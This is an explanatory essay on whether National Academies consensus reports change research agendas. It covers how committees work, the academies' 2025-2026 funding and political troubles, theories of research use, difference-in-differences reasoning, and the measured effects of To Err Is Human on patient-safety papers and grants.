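# Can expert consensus reports steer research on the risks of emerging technologies?

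## What consensus reports are and how they are made

In a consensus report, an appointed committee of experts states findings, and often recommendations, that its members jointly accept. Governments request these reports when a technology is moving faster than officials can follow, usually to learn both what the dangers are and what research would reduce them. In the United States, these requests usually go to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, three private nonprofit societies. The oldest has a congressional charter from 1863 that requires it to advise the government. Many older reports appeared under the name of the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm.

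Many of these reports end with a list of studies recommended for funding, which may or may not then be funded. A research agenda is the set of questions that funders and researchers treat as priorities, and it is visible in grant calls, awards and publications. A report steers the agenda if the agenda would have been different without it. This is hard to show because a committee rarely convenes on a subject before officials care about it, so the agenda might have changed anyway.

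The question matters because reports cost far less than the research they could redirect. The academies agree a price with each sponsor, study by study, but their accounts show the rough scale. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, put the National Research Council's total spending for 2025 at $189 million. Divided among the academies' hundreds of committees, that is less than $1 million per committee per year, and the real average must be lower, since the total also covers fellowships and grants that the academies pass on to others. The National Science Foundation (NSF), one of several federal research funders, has a budget of roughly $9 billion a year, so a report that redirected one percent of it would move about $90 million. If nobody acts on a report, the greater loss may be the time of the experts who wrote it. Around 6,000 experts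 a year volunteer for the academies' projects, according to the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*.

### One study from charge to release

The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) is an example of this procedure. It examined why networked computer systems were so easy to break and what research might help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, sponsored the study, meaning that they paid for it and agreed its questions. The idea came partly from outside the agencies. Fred Schneider, the Cornell computer scientist who chaired the committee, credited Steve Crocker of the payments company CyberCash, who became a committee member, with a seminal role in launching the study and shaping the committee.

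Before anyone picks a committee, the academies' staff and board members work out the study's charge, duration and cost with the sponsor. The charge, which the academies call the "statement of task", is a written statement of the questions the committee must answer. According to the National Academies' account of the process, an executive committee of the National Research Council's governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. The National Academy of Engineering adds that this review often changes what the sponsor and staff had proposed.

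Schneider's committee had five tasks. It was to propose a long-term research agenda that favored fundamental advances over incremental ones, recommend ways to get trustworthy systems into use, study the market for security products to see where federal research money would do the most good, suggest policies to improve those products, and assess the existing research programs of DARPA and of R2, the NSA's research office. DARPA and the NSA were also paying for the study.

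The charge gives the sponsor a large say in which questions the committee addresses, though the sponsor cannot dictate the answers. Outside reviewers check that the committee has answered every part of the charge and has not gone beyond it, so a question that the sponsor leaves out at the start will probably stay out.

The National Academies try to appoint committees that are both knowledgeable and balanced. These aims are in tension because the people who know a technology best often make their living from it. Ten of the thirteen members of Schneider's committee worked for companies, including AT&T, Intel and Microsoft, and some of those companies sold the kind of security product that the study was meant to improve. Members today must satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress added in 1997 after this committee had started work,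 also requires the academies to make their best efforts to avoid members with a relevant conflict and to disclose publicly any conflict they consider unavoidable.

The committee met nine times, starting in June 1996. It held three workshops, mostly with people from industry, and all its members visited the NSA to look at R2's program, which outsiders knew little about. It chose not to use classified information because it thought the task didn't require detailed knowledge of threats. Committees normally gather evidence in open session. At the first meeting of a 2019 National Academies study for the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, the agency's staff had forty minutes to present their perspective on the charge, and the committee had another forty-five to discuss it with them. Committees deliberate and draft their reports in private, without the sponsor.

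In April 1997 the committee released an interim report, and comments on it guided the later work. Twenty-six outside reviewers read the interim or final drafts. The field was small. Three of the reviewers are also listed in the acknowledgments as having advised the committee, and at least three worked for companies that had an employee on it.

The National Academies' current review guidelines allow a draft to go out for review only when all its authors are satisfied with it. Reviewers comment anonymously, the committee must consider every comment, and one or two other experts judge whether the revision is good enough. The academies may not show the report or disclose its findings to anyone outside, including the sponsor, until that process ends and all the authors have approved the revised text. After that, nobody may make more than minor editorial corrections. The academies publish the reviewers'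 names but keep their comments confidential.

These checks don't catch every error. In November 2026 the academies halted the release of a report on corrections and retractions in the scientific literature because some of its citations gave the wrong first names for authors. The report had already been through fact-checking and citation verification, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026). A second check found that the cited works existed and supported the text, and the report came out five days late.

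Studies typically take six to 18 months, with urgent ones shorter and broad ones longer, according to an archived National Academies web page for prospective sponsors. *Trust in Cyberspace* took more than two years from its first meeting.

### What the members have agreed to

A National Academies consensus report documents the evidence-based consensus of its authoring committee on the statement of task and represents the academies' position on that task, according to the standard wording printed in *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017). The agreement is therefore among a dozen or so chosen people, on questions somebody else set, and is not a survey of the field. The reviewers do not endorse the report. The academies ask them whether the evidence and arguments hold up, and explicitly not whether they agree with it. The sponsors do not endorse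 it either, and the front matter of *Trust in Cyberspace* includes the usual disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily theirs.

The guidelines also allow conclusions based mainly on value judgments or the committee's collective opinion rather than evidence, as long as the authors acknowledge this and give their reasons. A ranked list of research priorities probably contains a fair amount of such judgment, because no experiment can show which of two unexplored questions should get the money.

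Committees mostly deal with dissent before publication. Every author must approve the text both before and after review, which gives a single dissenter bargaining power. The guidelines describe no procedure for publishing a minority view. The likely result is wording that everyone can accept, and readers cannot tell whether a mild sentence reflects weak evidence or disagreement among the authors. Annenberg Classroom's *National Academies*, a guide for teachers and students, calls the recommendations "often cautious, even equivocal" and takes an unusually strong statement as a sign of wide scientific agreement. That is a sensible way to read them, though it makes it harder for officials to decide what to fund.

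### Reports that recommend and documents that do not

Some consensus reports recommend actions to a named body. Others, such as the international assessments of advanced AI, only set out what the evidence shows, how certain it is and where the gaps are, and leave the choice of action to the reader. The influence of the first kind can be judged by checking whether the body followed the recommendations, but an assessment has none to check, and any effect it has comes through what readers come to believe.

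The academies also publish documents that look much like consensus reports but lack their standing. A rapid expert consultation is a short text in which a few experts answer an urgent, narrow question. The National Academies tell potential sponsors that it contains no consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations. *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a recent example. Its three authors are themselves responsible for its content, and a family's legacy fund, rather than an agency, paid for it. Workshop proceedings record what individual speakers said and also carry no collective judgment.

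These lighter products make up much of the academies' output. In the NCBI Bookshelf collection of academy publications sponsored by the National Institutes of Health, 25 of the 33 titles from 2025 are workshop proceedings. So when a newspaper reports that "the National Academies say" something, the source may be a committee's agreed position, the views of three named people, or a remark by an audience member at a workshop.

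### What a recommendation has to move

Each recommendation should be addressed to a specific agency, legislature or company that has the power to act on it. The academies' reviewers look for this. The recipient must still act through a particular instrument, and instruments differ greatly in how many other people must agree to their use.

A report can most easily influence the grant solicitation, a public call in which a funding agency names the topics on which it wants proposals. Program officers write the call, researchers apply, and panels of other scientists usually rank the applications. If an agency has sponsored a report and has room in its budget, its officers can copy the committee's priorities into the next call without asking Congress. This route has become less predictable. In April 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets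 policy for the National Science Foundation, according to the Silencing Science Tracker, a log of government restrictions on science. In May, the White House budget office proposed that political appointees review every discretionary grant before it is awarded, to determine whether it advances the president's priorities. Under such a rule, appointees could block grants on a topic even after an agency had added it to a call on a committee's recommendation.

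Creating a new program, or greatly expanding an existing one, generally requires two decisions by Congress. An authorization is a law that sets up a program and permits spending on it up to a stated sum. An appropriation provides the money, and different committees handle it each year. Appropriations can fall far short of the authorized amount. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized steep growth in federal research budgets, but *NSF layoffs in 2025* (Buntz, 2025) reported that by April 2025 there were projections of a multibillion-dollar shortfall under the act. An authorization that echoes a report is therefore good evidence that legislators or their staff took up its ideas, but weak evidence that any laboratory received money.

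Voluntary standards are technical specifications that companies adopt because customers expect it or because their products must work together. They do not need a legislature's vote, but competing firms must agree on the text and then bear the cost of following it. Binding rules also apply to companies that would not adopt them by choice. An agency needs authority from a statute to issue such rules, and it must normally publish a draft, answer public comments and be ready to defend the result in court.

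The academies are more cautious about recommendations on budgets, statutes or the organization of government, which often involve the most money. Under the academies' published principles, these recommendations may have to pass an additional institutional review.

### Who pays for the advice

The academies receive no direct appropriation for their studies and rely largely on contracts and grants for particular projects. Federal agencies can hire them without competitive bidding. Annenberg Classroom's guide, which is some years old, put the federal share of their funding at about 85 percent. Sponsors decide whether a study happens but do not control its findings. The academies' principles say that work should have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. This makes a report more likely to reach someone receptive to it, but it also means that the academies may never form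 a committee to study a danger that no agency wants to examine.

That dependence became a serious problem in 2025. The academies had already run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, before the second Trump administration took office, according to Wadman (2025) in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*. The administration then began cancelling science grants and contracts, and the National Research Council lost more than 50 federal contracts. The council cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged five program divisions into two centers. The reorganization could eliminate up to a fifth of its advisory boards, according to Mervis (2025) in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm*.

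National Research Council spending fell 8 percent, from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, according to Zhang's summary of the academies' financial report, which was released on July 31, 2026. Spending on committee meetings and staff fell 14 percent, while money that the council passes on to others, such as fellowships, rose 12 percent. Spending of NSF funds fell 27 percent and of NASA funds 20 percent, but spending of Department of Energy funds rose 10 percent. A spokesperson cautioned that these figures do not measure cancelled awards, because a year's spending often draws on awards from earlier years. Some of the effect of contracts lost in 2025 may therefore not show until later. The organization still ended the year with a surplus of $3.6 million, helped by a hiring freeze, more donations and almost four times as much income from members' dues.

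The academies then faced a political threat as well as the financial one. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the education arm of the federal courts, removed a chapter on climate science from a reference manual for judges that it produces with the academies. Republican state attorneys general had complained that the chapter's authors sided with plaintiffs against oil companies. The academies kept the chapter on their own website. In May House Republicans asked the administration to investigate whether the academies should be suspended or debarred from federal contracts and grants, and in July Trump ordered officials to look at their funding. On August 7 the academies took the chapter down pending an independent review of how they had produced it (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). They stressed that the review concerned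 their procedures, not the validity of climate science.

According to Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*, the chapter's authors maintained that it had gone through extensive peer review by scientists and judges. The withdrawal appears to conflict with the academies' stated principle that they will not remove past reports that passed review from their websites, even if the context has changed. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) reported that the debarment question was still open at the end of September.

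## How a report could change research, and what would prove that it did

### What officials do with research

A report would change a research agenda most directly if an official read it and funded what it recommended. Social scientists who looked for this kind of influence in the 1970s seldom found it. Carol Weiss, a sociologist, and two colleagues at Columbia University interviewed 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science research in their jobs. Weiss reported in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) that 11 percent said never, 22 percent said not consciously, and 10 percent said yes but described no use. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7 percent described specific uses, despite probing that Weiss admitted came close to nagging. In the clearest case, a federal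 official said that data showing most alcoholics could be served as outpatients had changed the agency's emphasis.

Instrumental use means acting on advice in a way that somebody can point to. Conceptual use means coming to see a problem differently because of the advice, whether or not any single decision follows. Symbolic use means citing the advice to justify a decision already made. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace the first two terms to Robert Rich and the third to Karin Knorr, who both published in 1977, though writers often credit all three to Weiss. Knorr also counted announcing a study to look active while putting off a decision as symbolic use. Weiss's own term for slow conceptual change was "enlightenment".

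Weiss thought research mostly influenced policy in this slow way because large organizations often have no clear moment of decision. Staff in many offices take small steps, each drawing on what they already know, and these steps add up to a policy. A program officer might list a topic in a grant call because everyone in the field now thinks it matters, without remembering that a committee made the case for it five years earlier. The report would have steered the agenda, but there would be no record of its influence.

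Instrumental use has many more requirements, which are listed in AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Somebody with authority must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive before that person decides, and not conflict with a strong political interest. Weiss thought that when a single study did affect a decision directly, the decision was usually low-level and narrow. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to evaluators of government programs, Weiss added that new programs are much easier to influence than existing ones, which have supporters to defend them.

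If the same holds for research agendas, academy reports probably change grant calls more often than they change statutes, and new programs more often than old ones. Officials are also probably much more willing to praise or cite a report than to name something they did because of it. But instrumental use may be more common here than Weiss found, because the people who write grant calls are often scientists and may have asked for the advice, whereas Weiss's officials ran mental health services. A consensus report also has an advantage over a single study. In the 1987 address, Weiss observed that policymakers like commission reports because the members have already settled their differences, so an official can adopt the result without expecting much opposition.

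The three kinds of use are often hard to tell apart. Alkin and King quote an example from Donald Pelz, who reviewed the early studies. If evidence persuades an official to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the official has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that belief, the use is conceptual, and if the official then presents the evidence to a legislative committee in defense of B, it is symbolic. Someone reading only the hearing transcript sees the same citation in each case. The type of use also does not reveal how much influence the experts had, as Christensen (2022) notes in *Studying expert influence*. A government may appoint a commission purely for show and still change its policy because of what the commission writes.

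### Relevance, credibility and fairness

Weiss's work explains why direct use is rare, but it explains less about why officials act on one report and ignore another. David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues studied this question in water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. Their *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) argued that information affects decisions only if its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a choice users face, credible if it meets their standards of scientific adequacy, and legitimate if they see the process behind it as fair and open to their concerns. The group's better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the milder claim that efforts to inform decisions are more likely to work when they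 improve all three together.

In the 2002 version, each quality has a threshold, and advice that falls below any one of them fails. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific review intended for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but those governments had little interest in the questions its scientists asked and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, faced objections about its legitimacy in its early years. Its founders had concentrated on credibility, and participants from developing countries began to object that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

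Raising one quality can also lower another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but makes the experts more likely to answer questions that officials don't have. The academies compromise by letting the sponsor help write the charge but not see the drafts. Changing this balance has its own risks. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that reforms meant to make National Research Council panels more open and less conflicted might be weakening them.

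The tradeoff can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, and federal and university scientists built it. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser acted as intermediaries between the two groups. Cash and colleagues found that this arrangement made the model more relevant and more believable, and made it seem fairer to the people affected by its results. Several Texas water districts that wanted to limit pumping had no such connections and lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

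For academy reports, the theory implies that a technically excellent study will fail if its addressee has no use for the questions it answers. It also implies that a report should do better with a sponsor who helped to frame it than with that sponsor's critics. Both predictions are testable, but they are hard to test fairly. Cash and colleagues define the three qualities by what users perceive and do not say where the thresholds lie, so an analyst who already knows that a report failed can nearly always find somebody who thought it irrelevant or unfair. A proper test would record people's opinions of the report before anyone knew what became of it, but historians of old reports rarely have such records.

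### Timing

John Kingdon, a political scientist, put more weight on when a proposal arrives. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it, Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) divides policymaking into three streams: recognizing problems, working out policies, and politics. The streams mostly run separately, but they meet during short periods called policy windows, when attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, a window can open because of a new problem, a change of administration or a shift in the national mood. It closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single alternative emerges. A consensus committee can help prevent the last of these by giving officials one agreed proposal.

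On this view, the academies' slowness is a weakness. A study that begins after a crisis and takes 18 months may appear after legislators have moved on, whereas a report finished before the crisis is available when they look for ideas. If Kingdon was right, the uptake of reports should cluster around accidents, scandals and elections, and a neglected report may become influential years after its release. Measuring only the first twelve months would then miss a good deal of that influence.

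*Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024) describes an extreme case of bad timing. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and executives whom the president appoints, produced seven reports under George H. W. Bush. The White House released them all together in December 1992, a month before Bush left office, after a group of publishers sued for access to the council's documents. The reports may have had some effect inside the White House before then, but outside supporters had only a few weeks to press that administration to act on them.

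Kingdon's theory is also easy to misapply. If the only evidence that a policy window was open is that the policy changed, the theory can never be proved wrong. To test it, an analyst has to identify windows from outside events, such as an election or a large accident, and then check whether officials took up the reports that were ready at the time.

### Where an academy's authority comes from

Officials who cannot judge the science themselves have to decide whom to trust. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and policy, argued in 1987 that scientists strengthen their authority by drawing the boundary between science and policy themselves. Calling a question scientific implies that scientists should settle it. A ranked list of research priorities is hard to place on either side of that boundary because it rests partly on value judgments.

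Stephen Hilgartner examined how the National Academy of Sciences maintains its authority. *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (Hilgartner, 2000) summarizes a book that compares three academy reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy cancelled the third before publication. Hilgartner treats scientific advice as theater. The committee argues backstage, then presents a single view in public. The academy also publishes descriptions of its procedures that portray these private deliberations as objective and free of vested interests. Critics try to undermine this image by leaking documents, alleging bias or finding experts who disagree.

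The findings may still be right, but this suggests that two reports with equally good evidence could fare very differently if one committee's disagreements became public, and that opponents will often attack how a report was made. The recent dispute over the climate chapter in the judges' manual fits this, since the complaint was about the authors' loyalties and the academies responded by reviewing their own procedures. More openness would not necessarily help. Hilgartner points out that if outsiders can watch the meetings, members may have the sensitive conversations somewhere else.

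### What steering means

Weiss complained to evaluators in 1987 that after a study, things usually seemed to go on much as they would have without it. A report steers research if it changes the course research would otherwise have taken. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the report.

Under this definition, a report that prevented a funding cut may have steered research even though funding stayed flat, because Christensen counts it as influence when experts successfully defend a policy that others want to change. A report can also make a program start earlier. If a program starts in 2027 because of a report and would otherwise have started in 2030, the report deserves credit for only three years of grants. Steering doesn't have to improve research, either. Weiss warned that invalid ideas can spread through the policy world as easily as valid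 ones, and a committee could direct a decade of funding to a question that turns out not to matter.

A study may influence research before its report is published. Alkin and King describe "process use", in which people benefit from taking part in a study whatever its findings. If NSA staff began to rethink their research program when the *Trust in Cyberspace* committee visited, or when they read its interim report, a comparison of research before and after the final report would count some of the study's influence in the "before" period.

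### Four ways to mistake correlation for influence

If Congress doubles a field's budget a year after an academy report recommended it, a crisis may have caused both the report and the increase. After a serious accident, legislators may ask the academies for a study and also raise research budgets, and they might have raised the budgets just as much if the academies had declined. To separate the report's effect from the crisis's, researchers could look for a similar crisis that produced no report, or a report that appeared when there was no crisis.

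The sponsor may also have planned the program already. Evans and Matthews include legitimizing existing proposals among the political uses of advisory committees. An agency that wants a bigger program has a reason to pay for a study of whether the field needs one, and to ask for a research agenda in the study's charge. Budget requests and internal plans from before the study can show whether the agency already had a plan. Even if it did, the report could have made a difference, because an agency's plan may fail without outside support. The question is then whether Congress would have funded the plan without the report.

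Sometimes a committee writes down what its field already believes. Its members are usually leading researchers, and they may also sit on the panels that rank grant applications. If they and their colleagues had already decided that a topic was important, they would have proposed and approved more work on it even without a report. Christensen similarly points out that when governments do what experts wanted, they may have been influenced by someone else who wanted the same thing. If papers and grant applications were already increasing before the committee first met, the report may not have caused any later growth.

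The last error comes from the choice of cases, because people write histories of reports that seem to have mattered. According to Living Lab Radio, the National Research Council has produced more than 200 assessment reports a year. If one in twenty happened to precede a large rise in funding that it did not cause, there would be ten apparent successes every year, and each would make a persuasive story. A fair comparison must include reports that had no visible effect. Hilgartner's study did better than most, because two of the three reports it examined were failures.

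### A worked example

Suppose funders made 20 grants a year on some topic before a report and 50 a year afterward. The naive estimate of the report's effect is 50 − 20 = 30 grants a year. But suppose the number on comparable topics without a report rose from 20 to 40 over the same period. Something other than the report, perhaps a general increase in budgets, added 20 grants a year to those topics. If it would have added 20 to the first topic as well, the report's effect is (50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 grants a year.

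The second figure is valid only if, without the report, the topic would have grown by the same amount as the others. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, but it is more plausible if the topics had followed similar trends for several years before the report. It is least plausible when the committee was set up because the topic was already growing quickly.

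The comparison removes only the effects of things that influenced both topics. The 10 would still include the effects of a crisis that concerned only the first topic, or of a program the sponsor had already planned for it. A simple before-and-after study, such as one of patient safety research, can detect a jump, but further evidence is needed to show what caused it.

The report may also affect the comparison topics. Suppose there is only one, and funders took money from it to pay for five of the new grants. Without the report, both topics would have reached 45 grants a year, so the true effect is 5, but the calculation still gives 10. The calculation can also understate the effect. If the report drew attention to the comparison topic and raised it from 35 to 40 grants, the true effect on the first topic is 15.

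The effect is easier to calculate because both topics start at 20 grants. If the comparison topic had gone from 40 to 60, it would be unclear whether to expect the first topic to gain 20 grants, which would give an effect of 10, or to grow by half, which would give an effect of 20.

Chance matters too, because these numbers are small. If grant counts vary the way independent random events do, the variance of each count roughly equals the count. With one comparison topic and a single year on each side, the variances sum to 20 + 50 + 20 + 40 = 130. That gives a standard deviation of about 11, so an effect of 10 could easily be noise. Averaging over five years before and five years after would reduce the standard deviation to about 5, and the same result would be fairly good evidence of a real difference.

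Even a real difference in the counts may not mean the research changed, because some scientists will use the new vocabulary of the grant calls to describe work they were already doing. To tell whether it did, somebody has to read the proposals, or at least check whether new people entered the field.

### A ladder of evidence

Few studies of academy reports have a comparison as good as this one. Most rely on weaker evidence, which falls roughly into four grades.

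Citation is the weakest evidence that a report changed research. When a grant call, a bill or an agency strategy cites a report, it shows only that somebody involved knew the report existed. Christensen notes that officials sometimes cite experts to make a policy look evidence-based, and sometimes to reject their advice. Large citation counts are less sensitive to this than single citations. Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt used them to compare the influence that more than 600 expert commissions had on government policy papers.

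Stated credit, in which a person who took part in a decision says that the report affected it, is somewhat better evidence. Surveys can collect many such statements, and one asked more than 2,000 Australian officials about the influence of academic research. But officials know that they are supposed to base policy on evidence, so they may exaggerate the influence of research, and few people have first-hand knowledge of any particular decision. A statement is more convincing if it connects a specific recommendation to a specific action, but only 7 percent of Weiss's interviewees could do this.

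One form of evidence is a match between the report and the later decision, such as an agency funding the topics that the committee listed or a law containing the provisions it proposed. Software like that used to detect plagiarism can find copied passages. A match is stronger evidence when the shared details are unusual. If a report and a later program both call for "more research on security", that is very weak evidence of influence, but if both contain the same odd list of seven topics, one list probably came from the other or both came from an earlier document. Copied text may also be only background information, and advice that officials put into their own words leaves no matching text.

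The strongest of the four grades is a change measured against a comparison, as in the worked example. Only this grade involves estimating what would have happened without the report.

There can be strong evidence that a report changed research even when the weaker kinds of evidence are missing. If Weiss was right about how ideas spread, some reports have changed what researchers study even though no official cites or remembers them, so a missing citation is poor evidence that a report had no effect.

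Christensen also discusses process-tracing, which can strengthen evidence of any grade. The investigator uses documents and interviews to find out what the experts wanted, whether they had access to the decision-makers, how they made their case, how the decision-makers responded, and how much of the advice ended up in the decision. This takes so much work that most process-tracing studies cover only a handful of cases. It is still the best way to find out whether the sponsor had a plan before the committee met, which an investigator cannot learn from grant counts alone.

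## Before-and-after studies of publications and grants

The best statistical evidence that consensus reports change research comes from medicine rather than emerging technology. Researchers have counted papers and grants before and after a famous report on patient safety and six expert conferences at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Medicine is unusually easy to study this way because one database, MEDLINE, indexes most of its important journals under standard subject terms, and another lists federal health research grants. Work on the risks of a new technology is harder to count because it is scattered across conference papers, company laboratories and sometimes classified programs, and the names of its topics keep changing.

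The patient safety results may not carry over to other fields. Medical errors were already killing people in hospitals, and researchers could estimate how many. A committee on an emerging technology often has to warn about future harm, which gives legislators less reason to hurry. Congress also has less control over the research if companies pay for much of it. The effect of the patient safety report is probably closer to the best a report can achieve than to the average.

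### What changed after *To Err Is Human*

The Institute of Medicine, the academies' health arm, released *To Err Is Human* (2000) in November 1999, ahead of the printed edition. Its committee estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The committee blamed badly designed systems more than careless individuals and called for a 50 percent cut in errors within five years. One source for the death estimates, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, had been in print since 1991 but had attracted much less attention than the report did. After the release, 51 percent of Americans told pollsters that they had followed the news about medical errors closely.

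In 2006, five researchers published an interrupted time series, which compares a measure's level and trend before and after a dated event. They searched MEDLINE for English-language articles and compared November 1994 to November 1999 with the five years that followed. Four reviewers who did not know the hypothesis read the titles and abstracts of more than 12,000 articles and kept the 5,514 that were mainly about patient safety or medical errors. They sorted federal research awards for fiscal years 1995 to 2004 in the same way and kept 567. A fifth reviewer rechecked a tenth of the sample and agreed 86 percent of the time about which articles belonged.

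The researchers divided each count by the total number of MEDLINE articles or federal biomedical awards, so a general rise in publishing or budgets could not produce the result on its own. Their model had the form

log(expected count) = log(total) + a + b × time + c × after + d × time since release

where "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend that already existed, c is the sudden jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterward.

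The table gives their averages for the two periods. The last column is a simple extrapolation of what the second average would have been if the earlier trend had continued for five more years.

| Rate per 100,000 | Before | After | Earlier trend | After, if the trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patient safety articles | 59 | 164 | 3% a quarter | about 107 |
| Original research articles | 24 | 41 | 3% a quarter | about 43 |
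| Federal research awards | 5 | 141 | 62% a year | about 56 |

A rate that grows 3 percent a quarter rises about 1.8-fold over five years, so the earlier trend would account for a little under half of the increase in all articles. The rest of the increase is still large, and the jump at the time of the release, as estimated in the model, is 64 percent.

The rise in the average for original research from 24 to 41 is not by itself evidence that the report increased research, because the earlier trend would have produced about the same rise. In the model, original research fell 21 percent when the report came out, then grew faster than before, at 5 percent a quarter. It stayed below its old trend for about three years and ended the period roughly 16 percent above it. The published percentages are rounded, so the average projected from the old trend could be anywhere from 39 to 48, and that trend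 might have slowed without the report.

Most of the new writing was editorials, letters, reviews, news items and other pieces that were not original research. Subtracting original research from the total shows that these rose from 35 to 123 per 100,000. People can write an editorial in a week, so these would increase first. The rise shows that the report got doctors talking about patient safety, which is a real effect but different from getting them to study it.

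The subjects of the articles also changed. Malpractice, previously the most common subject, fell from 6 to 2 percent of articles, while organizational culture rose from 1 to 5 percent and became the most common. This matches the committee's argument about systems and is the kind of conceptual influence that Weiss thought was typical. However, the shares are small, and the reviewers agreed on an article's subject only 60 percent of the time.

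The case for a causal effect is stronger than usual because no single accident explains the timing. St.Pierre, Grawe and colleagues (2022) point out in *20 years after To Err Is Human* that nuclear power, chemicals, shipping and aviation developed their safety research after disasters, whereas medicine did so after a report. Still, other events overlapped with that report. For example, *An Organisation with a Memory*, a British report on the same problem, came out in June 2000, and MEDLINE covers journals from both countries. The 2006 researchers acknowledged that they had shown an association, not a cause.

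### How the money arrived

Federal awards did not rise significantly above their earlier trend until fiscal year 2001, when the rate jumped by 569 percent. The delay is informative because the increase came when Congress provided money.

The committee had recommended a center for patient safety inside the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a small federal agency that funds studies of how health care is delivered. The center was to start with $30 million to $35 million a year and grow to at least $100 million. A law that took effect in December 1999 gave AHRQ authority to study medical errors. The report was only days old by then, so legislators had almost certainly drafted the law before the report came out. AHRQ's director mentioned the new authority at a Senate appropriations subcommittee hearing on December 13, according to the Pink Sheet's *Medical Error Reduction Effort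 Will Be Led Initially By AHRQ (Formerly AHCPR)*.

The week before, President Clinton had given a task force of federal agencies 60 days to evaluate the committee's recommendations and propose further steps (Clinton, 1999, *Memorandum on Improving Health Care Quality and Ensuring Patient Safety*). The task force endorsed nearly all of the recommendations, according to AHRQ's *President Clinton announces new actions to improve patient safety*. But the administration requested only $20 million for the work, less than the committee had suggested for the first year.

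In *Senate Report 106-293* (2000), the Senate Appropriations Committee described hearings on the Institute of Medicine's report, called its findings "startling", and recommended $50 million for patient safety, $30 million more than the White House had requested. The final appropriation kept that sum and gave AHRQ, the agency the report had addressed, a total of $269.9 million for fiscal 2001, about a third more than the year before. Few claims of influence are so well documented, and it is hard to argue that the administration would have obtained the same sum without the report.

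However, AHRQ had been preparing a single call for patient safety research since early 1999, according to *A Strategic Approach for Funding Research* (2005), an account of the agency's program. It published the call within weeks of the report and funded six projects in 2000. Those projects roughly indicate what AHRQ would have funded without the report. In 2001 it issued six more calls and spent almost $50 million on 94 grants, contracts and other activities.

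The calls also resemble the recommendations. The committee had asked for "Centers of Excellence", evaluation of methods to identify errors, and dissemination of results, and AHRQ issued a call on each. This is imperfect evidence that the recommendations shaped the calls, because the agency also drew on a national research summit in September 2000 and a 1999 conference about working conditions in health care. Congress added its own priorities, and required almost half the 2001 money to go to projects that tested systems for reporting errors.

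*To Err Is Human* helped create a budget line for patient safety, but within three years other people were deciding how to spend it. HHS (2002), AHRQ's parent department, proposed $60 million for patient safety in the following year's budget, an increase of $5 million. The total reached about $80 million in 2004, still short of the committee's $100 million, and $50 million of that was reserved for health information technology. Leape and Berwick (2005), in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, complained that this change was "quickly starving the new recruits" who wanted to study other aspects of safety. Both had helped write the original report and so were not neutral, but AHRQ also reported that the vast majority of the projects planned for 2004 relied on information technology.

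### Why awards rose so much more than research

Awards per 100,000 rose 28-fold, while original research articles less than doubled. Much of the contrast comes from the starting points. MEDLINE added about 470,000 articles a year in this period, so research papers rose from roughly 110 to 190 a year (24 to 41 per 100,000), and awards rose from about four to 100 a year. The increases, about 80 papers and 100 awards, are therefore similar. Researchers around the world were already publishing on patient safety with other funding or none, whereas the US federal program had barely existed. The earlier 62 percent growth rate for awards rests on only about 20 awards in five years, so the 56 in the table deserves little weight.

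The MEDLINE count of papers also ended too soon, in November 2004, to capture the results of most of the new grants. AHRQ made the first large group of awards in 2001, for periods of up to five years, and the 16 main projects on error reporting were due to finish in 2004 or 2005. In *Leveraging Patient Safety Research*, Liang, Miao and colleagues estimated that papers lagged grants by three years. They chose the lag with the highest score on a measure of fit for which lower scores are usually better. The usual reading of their scores gives a lag of one year, which seems short for a research project.

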